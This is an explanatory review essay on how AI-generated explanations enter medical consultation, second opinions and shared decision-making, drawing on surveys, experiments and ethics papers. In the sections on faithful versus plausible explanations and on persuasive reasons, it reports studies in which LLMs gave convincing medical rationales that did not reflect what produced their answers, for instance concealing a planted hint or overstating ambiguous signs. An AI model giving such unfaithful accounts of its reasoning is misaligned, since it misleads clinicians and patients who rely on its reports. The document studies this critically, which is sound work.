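# How AI-generated explanations are used in professional consultation and shared decision-making

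## What AI explanations are and where they enter consultation

An AI explanation is anything an artificial intelligence system presents as the reason for its advice, such as a list of factors, a coloured patch on a scan, a few similar past cases or a paragraph of prose. Doctors, teachers and social workers see these explanations in decision support systems, software that offers a prediction or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to the professional. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text, also give them such explanations. These professionals also practise consultation, which means asking another professional for an opinion on a case, formally or informally. An AI explanation is therefore often used by people other than its first reader, as when a doctor repeats it to a colleague on the telephone, types some of it into a record and gives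 the patient a version of it.

Most of the figures on use come from medicine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, more than 80% of respondents used AI in their work, twice the share in 2023, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports on a study of OpenEvidence, an American service that answers clinical questions. The service's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 70% of surgeons' questions concerned non-surgical topics, which they might otherwise have asked a colleague about.

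### The kinds of explanation

The simplest output is a prediction with no reason given, such as "sepsis risk 30%" (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection), perhaps with a confidence level for that estimate. A model can base the 30% on thousands of comparable patients or on a handful, and the risk figure alone doesn't show which. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians, several of whom wanted to see how certain a prediction was and what data the model was based on.

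Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the prediction, usually shown as a bar chart. It is the most common type of explanation in the research. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) collected 82 user studies, of which 58 presented explanations of this type, and the most common method was SHAP. The Dutch clinicians preferred factor scores to the other formats they saw because they could read a bar chart at a glance. Some then distrusted the scores for being so easy to read, because they thought a hard case should not look that simple.

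For images, the equivalent explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. It shows where the model detected something but not what it detected. It can still reveal a flawed model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on marks peculiar to each hospital's X-rays instead of signs of disease. A heat map highlighting such a mark would give a radiologist reason to doubt the output.

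Some systems explain their output by retrieving similar past cases. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends this approach for users who want real cases as evidence. Its usefulness depends on how the system defines similarity. Röber and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which clinicians objected that patients who match on every recorded value can still fare differently.

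An LLM can write a rationale in ordinary sentences, and many products attach sources to it. OpenEvidence (2026) states that all its answers cite peer-reviewed literature. A citation is useful because it gives the reader somewhere to check a claim, but it does not establish that the source supports the claim or shaped the answer. *EviGen* (2026) describes a stricter design for patient records, in which the LLM must quote the record word for word under each factor and software flags any quotation that does not match. A clinician can then review the rationale without rereading the whole file. The matching proves that the quoted words are in the record, but the clinician must still judge whether they justify the conclusion.

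### One prediction taken apart

Take an invented patient in an emergency department. The model's average prediction, over the patients its developers used as a reference, is 12%. Her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, adds 9 percentage points. Her low blood pressure adds 6 and her age 3:

12% + 9 + 6 + 3 = 30%

The model in *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* takes all three of these inputs, though there age ranked first and the other two only in the middle. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the general form for SHAP, where f(x) is the prediction for one patient, E(f(X)) the average prediction, and each Φ the contribution of one input:

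f(x) = E(f(X)) + Φ₁ + … + Φ_d

The 9 points come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. In principle, the method gives the model its inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Suppose lactate adds 7 points before the model has the blood pressure and 11 points after, because the model assigns extra risk to the combination. Lactate comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its share is 9. Blood pressure adds 4 points without lactate and 8 with it, so its share is 6. Four points of the patient's predicted risk therefore come from the combination, which the bar chart does not show.

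This matters when the clinician asks what would happen if the lactate came down. Subtracting lactate's 9 points gives 21%. But removing the lactate value from the model and keeping the other two lowers the prediction by 11 points, to 19%, and substituting a normal lactate may give a different figure again. Günther and colleagues describe a heart disease model that, in one example, predicts a lower risk for the same patient at a greater age, because changing the age also alters the contributions of the other inputs. A doctor would naturally expect a higher risk, since the contributions for age rise from younger to older patients. That inference is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that each input acts independently of the rest, and a bar chart for one patient does not show whether it is.

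The 9 points describe how the model uses a number, and they also don't show that lactate causes sepsis. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal misreadings from published papers, among them the claim that one factor matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", and finds that no standard attribution method supports them without strong extra assumptions. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount the best-known cautionary example, in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. Those patients did well because hospitals treated them aggressively. An accurate attribution would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a reader who mistook that for a medical effect of asthma might send the patient home.

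The model's list also cannot include a fact that the model never received, and this is easy to forget at the bedside.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. The asthma bar would be a faithful explanation of a bad model. Written rationales can most easily be plausible without being faithful. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training. An LLM learns to continue text convincingly, and its rationale is more of that text, so it may not record the computation behind the answer.

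In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested whether the clinical concepts LLMs cite to explain their answers actually affect those answers. They put 150 medical exam questions to six LLMs, most of them small or older, and asked each to name the concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. This probably overstates how often the explanations were wrong, because if four findings all point to the same disease, removing one should not change the answer, even for a model that used all four. Deletions changed the answer least often on easy questions. Overlapping findings could explain this as well as the paper's interpretation, that the models took shortcuts and rationalised their answers afterwards.

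Testing models with planted hints avoids this difficulty because the cause of the error is known. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line to 100 exam questions naming a wrong option as the correct one. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered most of the questions correctly without the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. The hint was artificially blunt, but something similar can happen in consultation. If a doctor includes a colleague's suspicion in a question, the model may return it as a conclusion and give medical reasons for it without mentioning the colleague.

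Written rationales do carry some information about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer on a slightly different case. Across 18 LLMs and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled every observer. The observers were other AI models, and doctors may do better or worse. On this evidence, a rationale offers useful clues that still need checking, and it is a poor substitute for a log of how the answer was produced.

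Overreliance means that a professional follows AI advice when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. These terms suit advice such as "treat for sepsis" better than a probability such as 30%, because no single patient's outcome can confirm or refute a probability.

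### How professionals consult without AI

The least formal kind of consultation is the corridor question, which American doctors call a curbside, where a specialist answers without seeing the patient. In *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, Gwiazdon and Stead (2026) surveyed internists and infectious disease specialists at one teaching hospital, and 90 of 398 replied. More than 70% had never had formal training in curbside consultation. About 96% of the specialists said that details identifying the patient were usually or always shared, compared with 44% of the internists.

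In an e-consult, a primary care provider sends a written question to a specialist, who answers without seeing the patient. *The Utilization of Electronic Consultations (eConsults) to Address Emerging Questions* examined 268 such cases about long COVID in Ontario. Providers received advice on a new or additional course of action in 59% of cases, and in 38% they dropped a referral they had been considering. The weakness is that the specialist relies on second-hand information. One provider in *A qualitative investigation of uninsured patient and primary care provider perspectives* admitted they did not always know the right questions to ask, and missed having someone feel the knuckles and listen to the heart.

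In a formal second opinion, another professional reviews the case afresh, often with the patient in the room. Specialist consultations on hospital wards are a related routine. For *Patient and Clinician Perceptions of Factors Relevant to Ideal Specialty Consultations*, Roche, Johansson and colleagues (2022) interviewed 38 doctors, patients and relatives at a Boston hospital and identified 11 exchanges of information in an ideal consultation, from settling the question to telling the patient the plan. These exchanges follow mostly unwritten rules. An exchange may never happen, come at the wrong time or leave someone out, and the information in it may be incomplete, inaccurate or misunderstood. One specialist complained that the intern who places the request often asks a different question from the one the senior doctor had in mind. Such interviews cannot measure how often these failures happen,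 but they show that reasons were being lost or misunderstood between colleagues well before any software supplied them.

Other forms of consultation involve more people. A multidisciplinary team meeting is a regular meeting where specialists decide on cases. In cancer care it is called a tumour board, and its members argue from shared concepts, such as the stage of a tumour. They reach a team decision, which is one that several professionals make together. In supervision, a trainee or a social worker presents a case to someone senior, who may overrule them. At a child protection meeting, social workers may sit with police, health staff and teachers to judge whether a child is safe, often with the parents present. School meetings about extra support for a pupil have a similar mix of people. When the parents have a real say, the meeting also becomes shared decision-making, in which a professional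 makes a decision together with the person it affects or that person's family.

### From the screen to the family

If the invented patient had come in after a seizure and a nurse had drawn her blood a few minutes later, the seizure could have temporarily raised her lactate without any infection, but the model has no input for seizures.

An LLM can change an explanation when it puts it into words. For example, a screen might show a 30% sepsis risk and three bars for the factors behind it, with an LLM's summary for busy readers above them: "High sepsis risk, driven by raised lactate, which indicates poor oxygen supply to the tissues." The summary replaces 30% with "high" and describes lactate's share of the prediction as driving the risk. The remark about oxygen comes from the LLM's general medical text, not from the model that calculated the risk. Real systems also make such changes. In an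 example from *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), an attribution method gave weights to eight factors behind a diabetes prediction, but the LLM's written version ended by attributing the classification to just one.

The doctor on duty, still in training, telephones the intensive care specialist and says, "The sepsis tool has flagged her, and her lactate is up." It is ordinary to shorten findings this way. *A Data Model for Teleconsultation in Managing High-Risk Pregnancies* describes teaching hospitals where residents summarise the findings and pass only the prominent points to the physician on call. But here the specialist hears the flag and the lactate as two separate pieces of evidence, when the lactate accounts for half of the rise behind the flag. Had the doctor passed on the three bars, the specialist might have asked when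 the nurse took the blood, and the answer could have cast doubt on both the lactate and the flag.

The consultation is then recorded as "Discussed with intensive care, probable sepsis, antibiotics started," with no mention of the software. The morning team reads this as an agreement between two doctors and cannot see that both relied on the same output. If the call had been a passing question in a corridor, there might be no note at all, although in Gwiazdon and Stead's survey, 62% of internists and 74% of infectious disease specialists said that such advice often reaches the record.

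The patient's daughter hears that "the blood tests point to an infection". She knows to the minute when the seizure happened, but nobody gave her a reason to mention it. Roche and colleagues found that the exchanges teams commonly left out included those with patients and families.

If the patient never had sepsis, this was overreliance by at least two doctors, one of whom never saw the screen. Her case raises three questions. How are explanations passed on, and does what remains of them help the next person decide? Does the explanation on the screen support the telephone call, or would it have replaced the call on a busier night? And who answers for the decision to give antibiotics: the doctor who ordered them, the specialist who agreed, the hospital that bought the software or the company that built it? The last question concerns both accountability, the duty to explain and answer for a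 decision, and liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Some laws also require an explanation of the AI's part in the decision, which nobody could give from this night's record.

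## Theories of what an explanation adds to a second opinion

A colleague's second opinion can help a doctor by differing from the doctor's own, which exposes a possible error, and by giving reasons the doctor can weigh and dispute. An AI system can also give a different answer, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether its explanation gives reasons in the same sense, and whether that matters if the system is accurate enough.

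### Whether an AI can be a peer

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, define a second opinion as a full assessment of the evidence, made as carefully as if it were the first diagnosis. A patient or doctor may request one, or a rule may require one, as in German breast cancer screening. Software that only adds information does not meet this definition, so their argument concerns systems that reach their own diagnosis.

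Philosophers call it peer disagreement when two people of equal standing draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Kempt and Nagel adopt the equal weight view, on which neither opinion counts for more and each doctor should become less confident. The doctor in charge still decides, but must now justify whichever diagnosis they choose. Normally the two doctors settle the disagreement by exchanging reasons. One points to a finding that the other underrated, or they agree that they need another test.

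Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor cannot discuss a disagreement with an AI as they could with a colleague. The system works from correlations in its training data, and no argument from the doctor will change how it reads a scan. The doctor could adjust its settings, but would probably keep adjusting them until the output looked sensible, which defeats the purpose of a check. Explanation methods help only partly. They may list influential factors, but the doctor has to interpret these as reasons using their own medical assumptions, whereas a colleague states the reasons and how much each one mattered. A doctor who gets a contrary output must therefore either follow advice they cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

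Kempt and Nagel's solution is the "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis, then consults the AI, and must ask another doctor only if the AI's output contradicts the diagnosis. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that the doctor could not simply adopt the colleague's view, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. But a sensible doctor would not ignore it either, and would probably ask someone else, as the rule requires.

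The rule works only if the doctor decides first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary for the BMJ's blog, Kempt and Nagel concede that a doctor may look at the output and fit the diagnosis to it. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis, and an appeal to professional ethics. Alarm systems cannot work that way. With the hypothetical sepsis patient, the software raised the alarm before the doctor had formed an opinion, so there was no opinion to contradict and the rule would not have required the telephone call.

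The argument also predates chatbots that can reply to a doctor. A doctor can now tell an LLM that the patient had a seizure and see it change its diagnosis, which looks a lot like an exchange of reasons. But in the experiments with planted hints, LLMs gave medical reasons for answers that a hint had produced, so the reasons an LLM gives may not be what led to its answer. Colleagues rationalise too, and a doctor can use a colleague's good argument whatever led the colleague to it. Perhaps it is enough that the doctor can check the argument on its merits. Kempt and Nagel's point about responsibility would still stand, because an LLM cannot be held responsible for its advice.

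### Finding out what a disagreement is about

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, give the explanation a larger role. They imagine a doctor who uses an AI as a check in three cases of possible breast cancer. In the first, the doctor copies the patient's history wrongly and plans a first treatment for someone who has already been treated, and the AI detects the mistake. In the second, the AI misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a person with no complaints. In the third, the doctor sees no cancer and the AI reports an early tumour, but the doctor can see how someone might reach that result.

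They call only the conflict over the possible early tumour a meaningful disagreement, because in that case the doctor can follow how the AI reached its output. The doctor must then respond to the output with reasons, as with a colleague's view, but keeps the final say and with it a "prerogative to be wrong". They expect that without this protection, doctors would avoid proposing rare diagnoses that the AI might contradict, or would wait for the AI's output and agree with it.

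When a doctor and an AI disagree, the doctor does not know at first whether the cause is their own mistake, an AI malfunction or a hard case. A good explanation helps the doctor tell these apart, for instance by showing which earlier treatment the AI took into account. A plausible but unfaithful explanation makes this harder, because it can make a malfunction look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

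Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that every disagreement must be resolved in favour of one side. Their example is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. Pozzi and colleagues object to using the rule of disagreement in this case because treatment may be urgent and because another doctor might propose a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug.

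On this account, Parker would ask why the AI disagrees. The AI may have relied mainly on the scan, while Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard the patient's fear of bleeding. The two may also weigh the same risks differently, or the choice may depend on what the patient values. Parker might then choose a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding.

The questions are good, and an explanation that lists the AI's inputs would answer the most basic one, which is whether the AI had the bleeding history. The compromise is harder to defend. If the AI recommended the full dose only because it lacked information that Parker has, its recommendation gives her no reason to move halfway towards that dose. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard protocol for disagreements, but a junior doctor working at night may need one.

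### Accuracy without explanation

Another response to an opaque second opinion is to stop requiring reasons for it. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still do not fully understand why lithium steadies mood, but medicine accepts such drugs because they work. London argued that AI should meet the same standard, so that proven accuracy at a defined task matters more than knowing how the system works. Bjerring and Busch, whose view Pozzi and colleagues discuss, go further. They hold that a doctor who follows the evidence will align their verdict with a superior AI, although they worry about how this affects patient-centred care.

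Kempt and Nagel reply that accuracy decides a disagreement in favour of one side without resolving it. They argue that a track record describes cases as a whole, and that doctors do not accept a colleague's diagnosis merely because the colleague is usually right. This seems too strong, because a track record is also evidence about each case it covers. If a system errs on 5% of similar patients and the doctor on 20%, the system's output deserves more weight even without an explanation.

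A better reply is to ask which patients the record covers. The pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays could score well on images from those hospitals and fail on images from elsewhere, and no one could predict that failure from the score alone.

Many people hoped that explanations would give that warning case by case. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current methods cannot justify a single decision. Viewers of a heat map have to guess which feature in the coloured region influenced the model, and they tend to guess the one they would have used themselves. The map then reassures them whether or not the model is right. Ghassemi and her co-authors thought such methods could help examine a model's behaviour over many cases,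 but favoured thorough validation for protecting individual patients. Pozzi and colleagues share some of these doubts and point to Durán and Jongsma's proposal that doctors should judge an output by signs of the system's reliability that lie outside the algorithm.

The argument of Ghassemi and her co-authors is convincing when an explanation is meant to justify a decision, but less convincing when it gives someone a reason to doubt one. No bar chart could have established that the sepsis patient had an infection, but the bar for lactate could have given anyone who knew about the seizure a reason to distrust the alarm. A reader who finds no such reason learns much less, because the explanation may have omitted it.

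### Explanations that the user can check

Fok and Weld (2023) claim in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's advice. They focus on this rather than on how well the explanation describes the model. They measure success by complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

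A maze illustrates how an explanation can help a user check an AI's answer. If the AI's answer is only that a route exists from entrance to exit, the user must accept this, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a route, the user can trace it in seconds, and has to solve the maze only when the highlighted route runs through a wall. Even an AI that is less accurate than its user can help in this way. Computer scientists know the pattern from problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. It doesn't work when the AI's answer is that no route exists, because there is nothing to highlight, and a faulty route does not prove that there is no good one.

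Faithfulness hardly matters on this account, because a highlighted route is equally useful however the AI found it. Most explanations in the research instead describe how the model weighed its inputs, and a user cannot check a diagnosis from that.

Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, the team achieved complementary performance, meaning it beat both the person and the AI working alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. The team fell short of complementary performance in 21 of these and achieved it in three, but in those three, advice with a confidence score worked too. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable. The kind of task may also account for some of the difference, because the five successes came from mazes and question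 answering, while the only medical task, sepsis treatment, was among the failures.

Few medical answers can be checked on the spot, as a path through a maze can. A patient's later course may confirm a diagnosis, but the doctor has to act before then. Doctors can often check the premises, though. A radiologist can look at the spot where the AI reports a fracture, and a doctor can find the quoted line in the record or ask when the nurse drew the blood. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree that depends partly on the person. This implies, though they do not say so, that in a consultation the claim is worth passing on along with the conclusion, because a specialist may be able to check at once a claim that a junior doctor cannot. They do note a similar idea in the psychology of groups, demonstrability, which is how readily one member can convince the others of a correct answer.

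### What agreement is worth

The rule of disagreement treats a case as settled once doctor and AI agree. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. The two may have reached the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and a doctor who cannot see why the AI agrees cannot tell whether this has happened. To be consistent, the rule would then have to require another doctor in every case, and using the AI would make diagnosis slower instead of faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues, cited by Pozzi and colleagues, use the term "false confirmation" for cases where doctor and AI agree and are both wrong.

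When two advisers agree, the chance that both are wrong depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of yes/no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. They agree in 68% of cases, and 4 ÷ 68 = 5.9% of those agreements are wrong.

Now suppose their errors correlate at 0.5, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together. The share of cases where both are wrong and the share where both are right each rise by 8 percentage points (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08).

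| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| They disagree | 32 | 16 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 5.9% | 14.3% |

When the errors are correlated, agreement still lowers the chance that the doctor is wrong from 20% to 14.3%. But disagreement with the AI now exposes only 8 of the doctor's 20 errors in 100 cases, instead of 16. The correlated pair would still look better to the people involved, because the doctor and the AI disagree half as often.

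The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. Errors can correlate because some cases are hard for everyone, or because doctor and AI rely on the same misleading test. They also correlate when one adviser has read the other's explanation and been persuaded by it. This affects the colleague who is called in when doctor and AI disagree. In the 32 disagreements in the independent column, doctor and AI are each right half the time. A colleague who is also wrong on 20% of questions, and who judges independently of both, will settle 20% of these disagreements wrongly. If the colleague's errors correlate with the AI's at 0.5, that rises to 35%. In the 16 cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong, the colleague would side with the AI 60% of the time.

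A colleague who has read the AI's explanation is a weaker check than one who hasn't, unless the colleague can verify the explanation. In that case, reading it may remove more errors than it spreads. One way to get both an independent opinion and a check of the explanation is for the colleague to give an opinion on the patient before reading it.

The arithmetic also partly answers Jongsma and Sand. With independent errors, the rule calls for a colleague in 32 cases out of 100 and reduces the errors from 20 to 10.4. The remaining errors are the 4 false agreements and the fifth of the 32 disagreements that the colleague gets wrong. Asking a colleague about the other 68 cases as well would change nothing if the three simply voted, because the doctor and AI would outvote the colleague. Any benefit would have to come from the reasons the colleague gave. As correlation rises, more of the errors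 occur in cases where the doctor and AI agree, which the rule doesn't refer to a colleague, so Jongsma and Sand's objection becomes stronger.

### The case for AI alone

All of this assumes that the AI is about as good as the doctor. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI will soon be better. They maintain that generative AI already equals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a supervising doctor will make its results worse. They think autonomous AI could be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

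Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI improved results where the people were better to begin with and worsened them where the AI was better. The essay attributes the worse results to algorithm aversion (the tendency to override a program even after learning that it is more accurate) and to the loss of skill in doctors who rely on AI. It also reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 internists who worked on 302 of them. In another comparison it cites, a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, but those doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the result doesn't show how the system would fare against doctors who could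 consult one another.

The central claim is still plausible, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the doctor is still wrong on 20% of questions but the AI on only 5%, with independent errors. They disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the AI is right in 19 of them. A doctor who always overrules the AI raises the number of errors from 5 to 20, and one who always defers to it leaves the number at 5. Asking a colleague to settle the disagreements does slightly worse than the AI alone. A colleague who is wrong 20% of the time settles 4.6 of the 23 wrongly, and the doctor and AI agree on one wrong answer, for a total of 5.6 errors. Human review helps only if something picks out the four cases where the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. An explanation might do so if the doctor or the colleague can verify it, but not if it is merely persuasive. A fact about the patient that the AI never received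 might also do so.

The American Medical Association (AMA) disputes both the essay's evidence and its idea of medicine. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, AMA chief executive John Whyte objected that many of the studies were simulations, not blinded experiments, and cited research in which most patients could not communicate effectively with LLMs. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the forecast concerned the next four years. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI, and the AMA represents doctors.

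Whyte's other objection is about the role of doctors. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asked, "Is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" and said he did not think so. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, takes a similar view in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), though he is closer than Whyte to the other camp. He expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks that Emanuel and his co-authors neglect what doctors offer beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment. This is a good reason to keep doctors in medicine, but it does not show that a doctor should be able to overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

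The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) assigns clinical judgement and accountability to doctors. However, a hospital could hold a doctor accountable for a decision that the doctor's involvement made worse. The framework's demand that training preserve "independent clinical expertise" is more useful, because a reviewer who has learned to reason like the AI will tend to miss its errors. In a separate policy, the AMA commits to helping set standards for explainability and for attributing evidence, so that doctors can evaluate the advice they receive.

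## Experiments with professionals deciding alone

Researchers can test AI explanations by giving professionals written cases or images, randomly varying what the AI shows them, and scoring their answers. If the researchers know the right answers and include some wrong advice, they can distinguish overreliance from underreliance. These experiments are only indirect evidence about consultation, because no colleague takes part. They test how well a professional judges the AI's advice before consulting a colleague or instead of consulting one.

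In an influential early experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians short cases of acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, but the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but most clinicians apparently did not recognize this warning sign.

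### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heat maps, which are hard to read, with plain-language rationales. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training had a short lesson on the signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person then judged 12 photographs, which showed either melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of each person's 12.

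All participants saw the AI's prediction. Depending on the group, it came with a confidence level, a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an LLM-written rationale. Overall, AI advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
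| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong, and the LLM rationale had the largest effect in both cases. The extra harm from wrong rationales was barely statistically significant.

The last column depends on how often the AI was right, which the researchers set. Compared with the bare prediction, the rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the rationale would raise the average only where the AI was right more than 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). With an AI that was right half the time, people would do 3.9 points worse with rationales, and 3 points worse with the prediction alone, than with no AI. The average also counts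 a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm, and most of the improvement in this experiment came from people no longer mistaking harmless moles for cancer.

A separate image model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, then wrote a rationale for whatever diagnosis it received. The rationales therefore could not be faithful explanations of how the image model reached its diagnoses, even when those diagnoses were correct. GPT-4V rarely invented a sign. More often it described an ambiguous feature as a clear one. When the image model called an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other, a warning sign the participants had just learned.

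Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people gained more from poor LLM rationales than from poor heat maps or poorly chosen similar images, so they were evidently not judging the explanations by their quality. Newer LLMs can diagnose from the photograph themselves and may give better reasons. But in the experiments with planted hints described earlier, more recent models also gave convincing medical reasons for wrong answers.

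### Doctors and the same kinds of explanation

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses, in order, from a photograph alone, without the patient's age or history. The AI was right about 79% of the time on average. Without its advice, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and anywhere in their top three in 16.1%. AI advice raised these rates by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points, respectively.

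These doctors improved most with the bare prediction, by 25.8 points, and least with the LLM rationale, by 17.7 points, but the difference is uncertain. Only about 38 doctors saw each kind of explanation, and the result is compatible with the rationale being anywhere from 21 points worse than the bare prediction to 4 points better. Zewe therefore overstates the finding in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, by reporting that clinicians performed best with only a prediction.

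The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, but this doesn't show that they resisted wrong advice, which is the paper's main claim about them. They were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same as one who kept it.

The evidence of underreliance is clearer. The doctors saw a correct prediction in roughly four out of five cases, yet put the correct diagnosis first in only a third. Their top-three accuracy improved twice as much as their first-choice accuracy, which suggests that they often added the AI's diagnosis below their own. That might be sensible in a consultation, because it keeps the possibility open for the next person, but as a final decision it would have wasted much of the AI's correct advice.

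To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers tested 320 medical students on the doctors' task. The students followed the AI more closely than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. A larger share of them also counted as "deferential", which the researchers define as getting right answers only on images where the AI was right too. This label is a poor measure of obedience on a hard task. A doctor who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both of two images on which the AI is also wrong, and would then count as deferential. For a lay person with 69.7% accuracy on the mole task, the same chance is 9%. The definition also helps to explain why deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice. The researchers interpret that finding as a sign that the people most in need of help are the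 easiest to mislead.

Expertise probably protects people to some extent. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, lead author Orson Xu explains that an expert can compare an explanation with existing knowledge, but for someone with less experience, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps to the extent that the reader can verify it. For example, a person who has just learned what an irregular border is cannot easily tell whether an LLM is exaggerating one.

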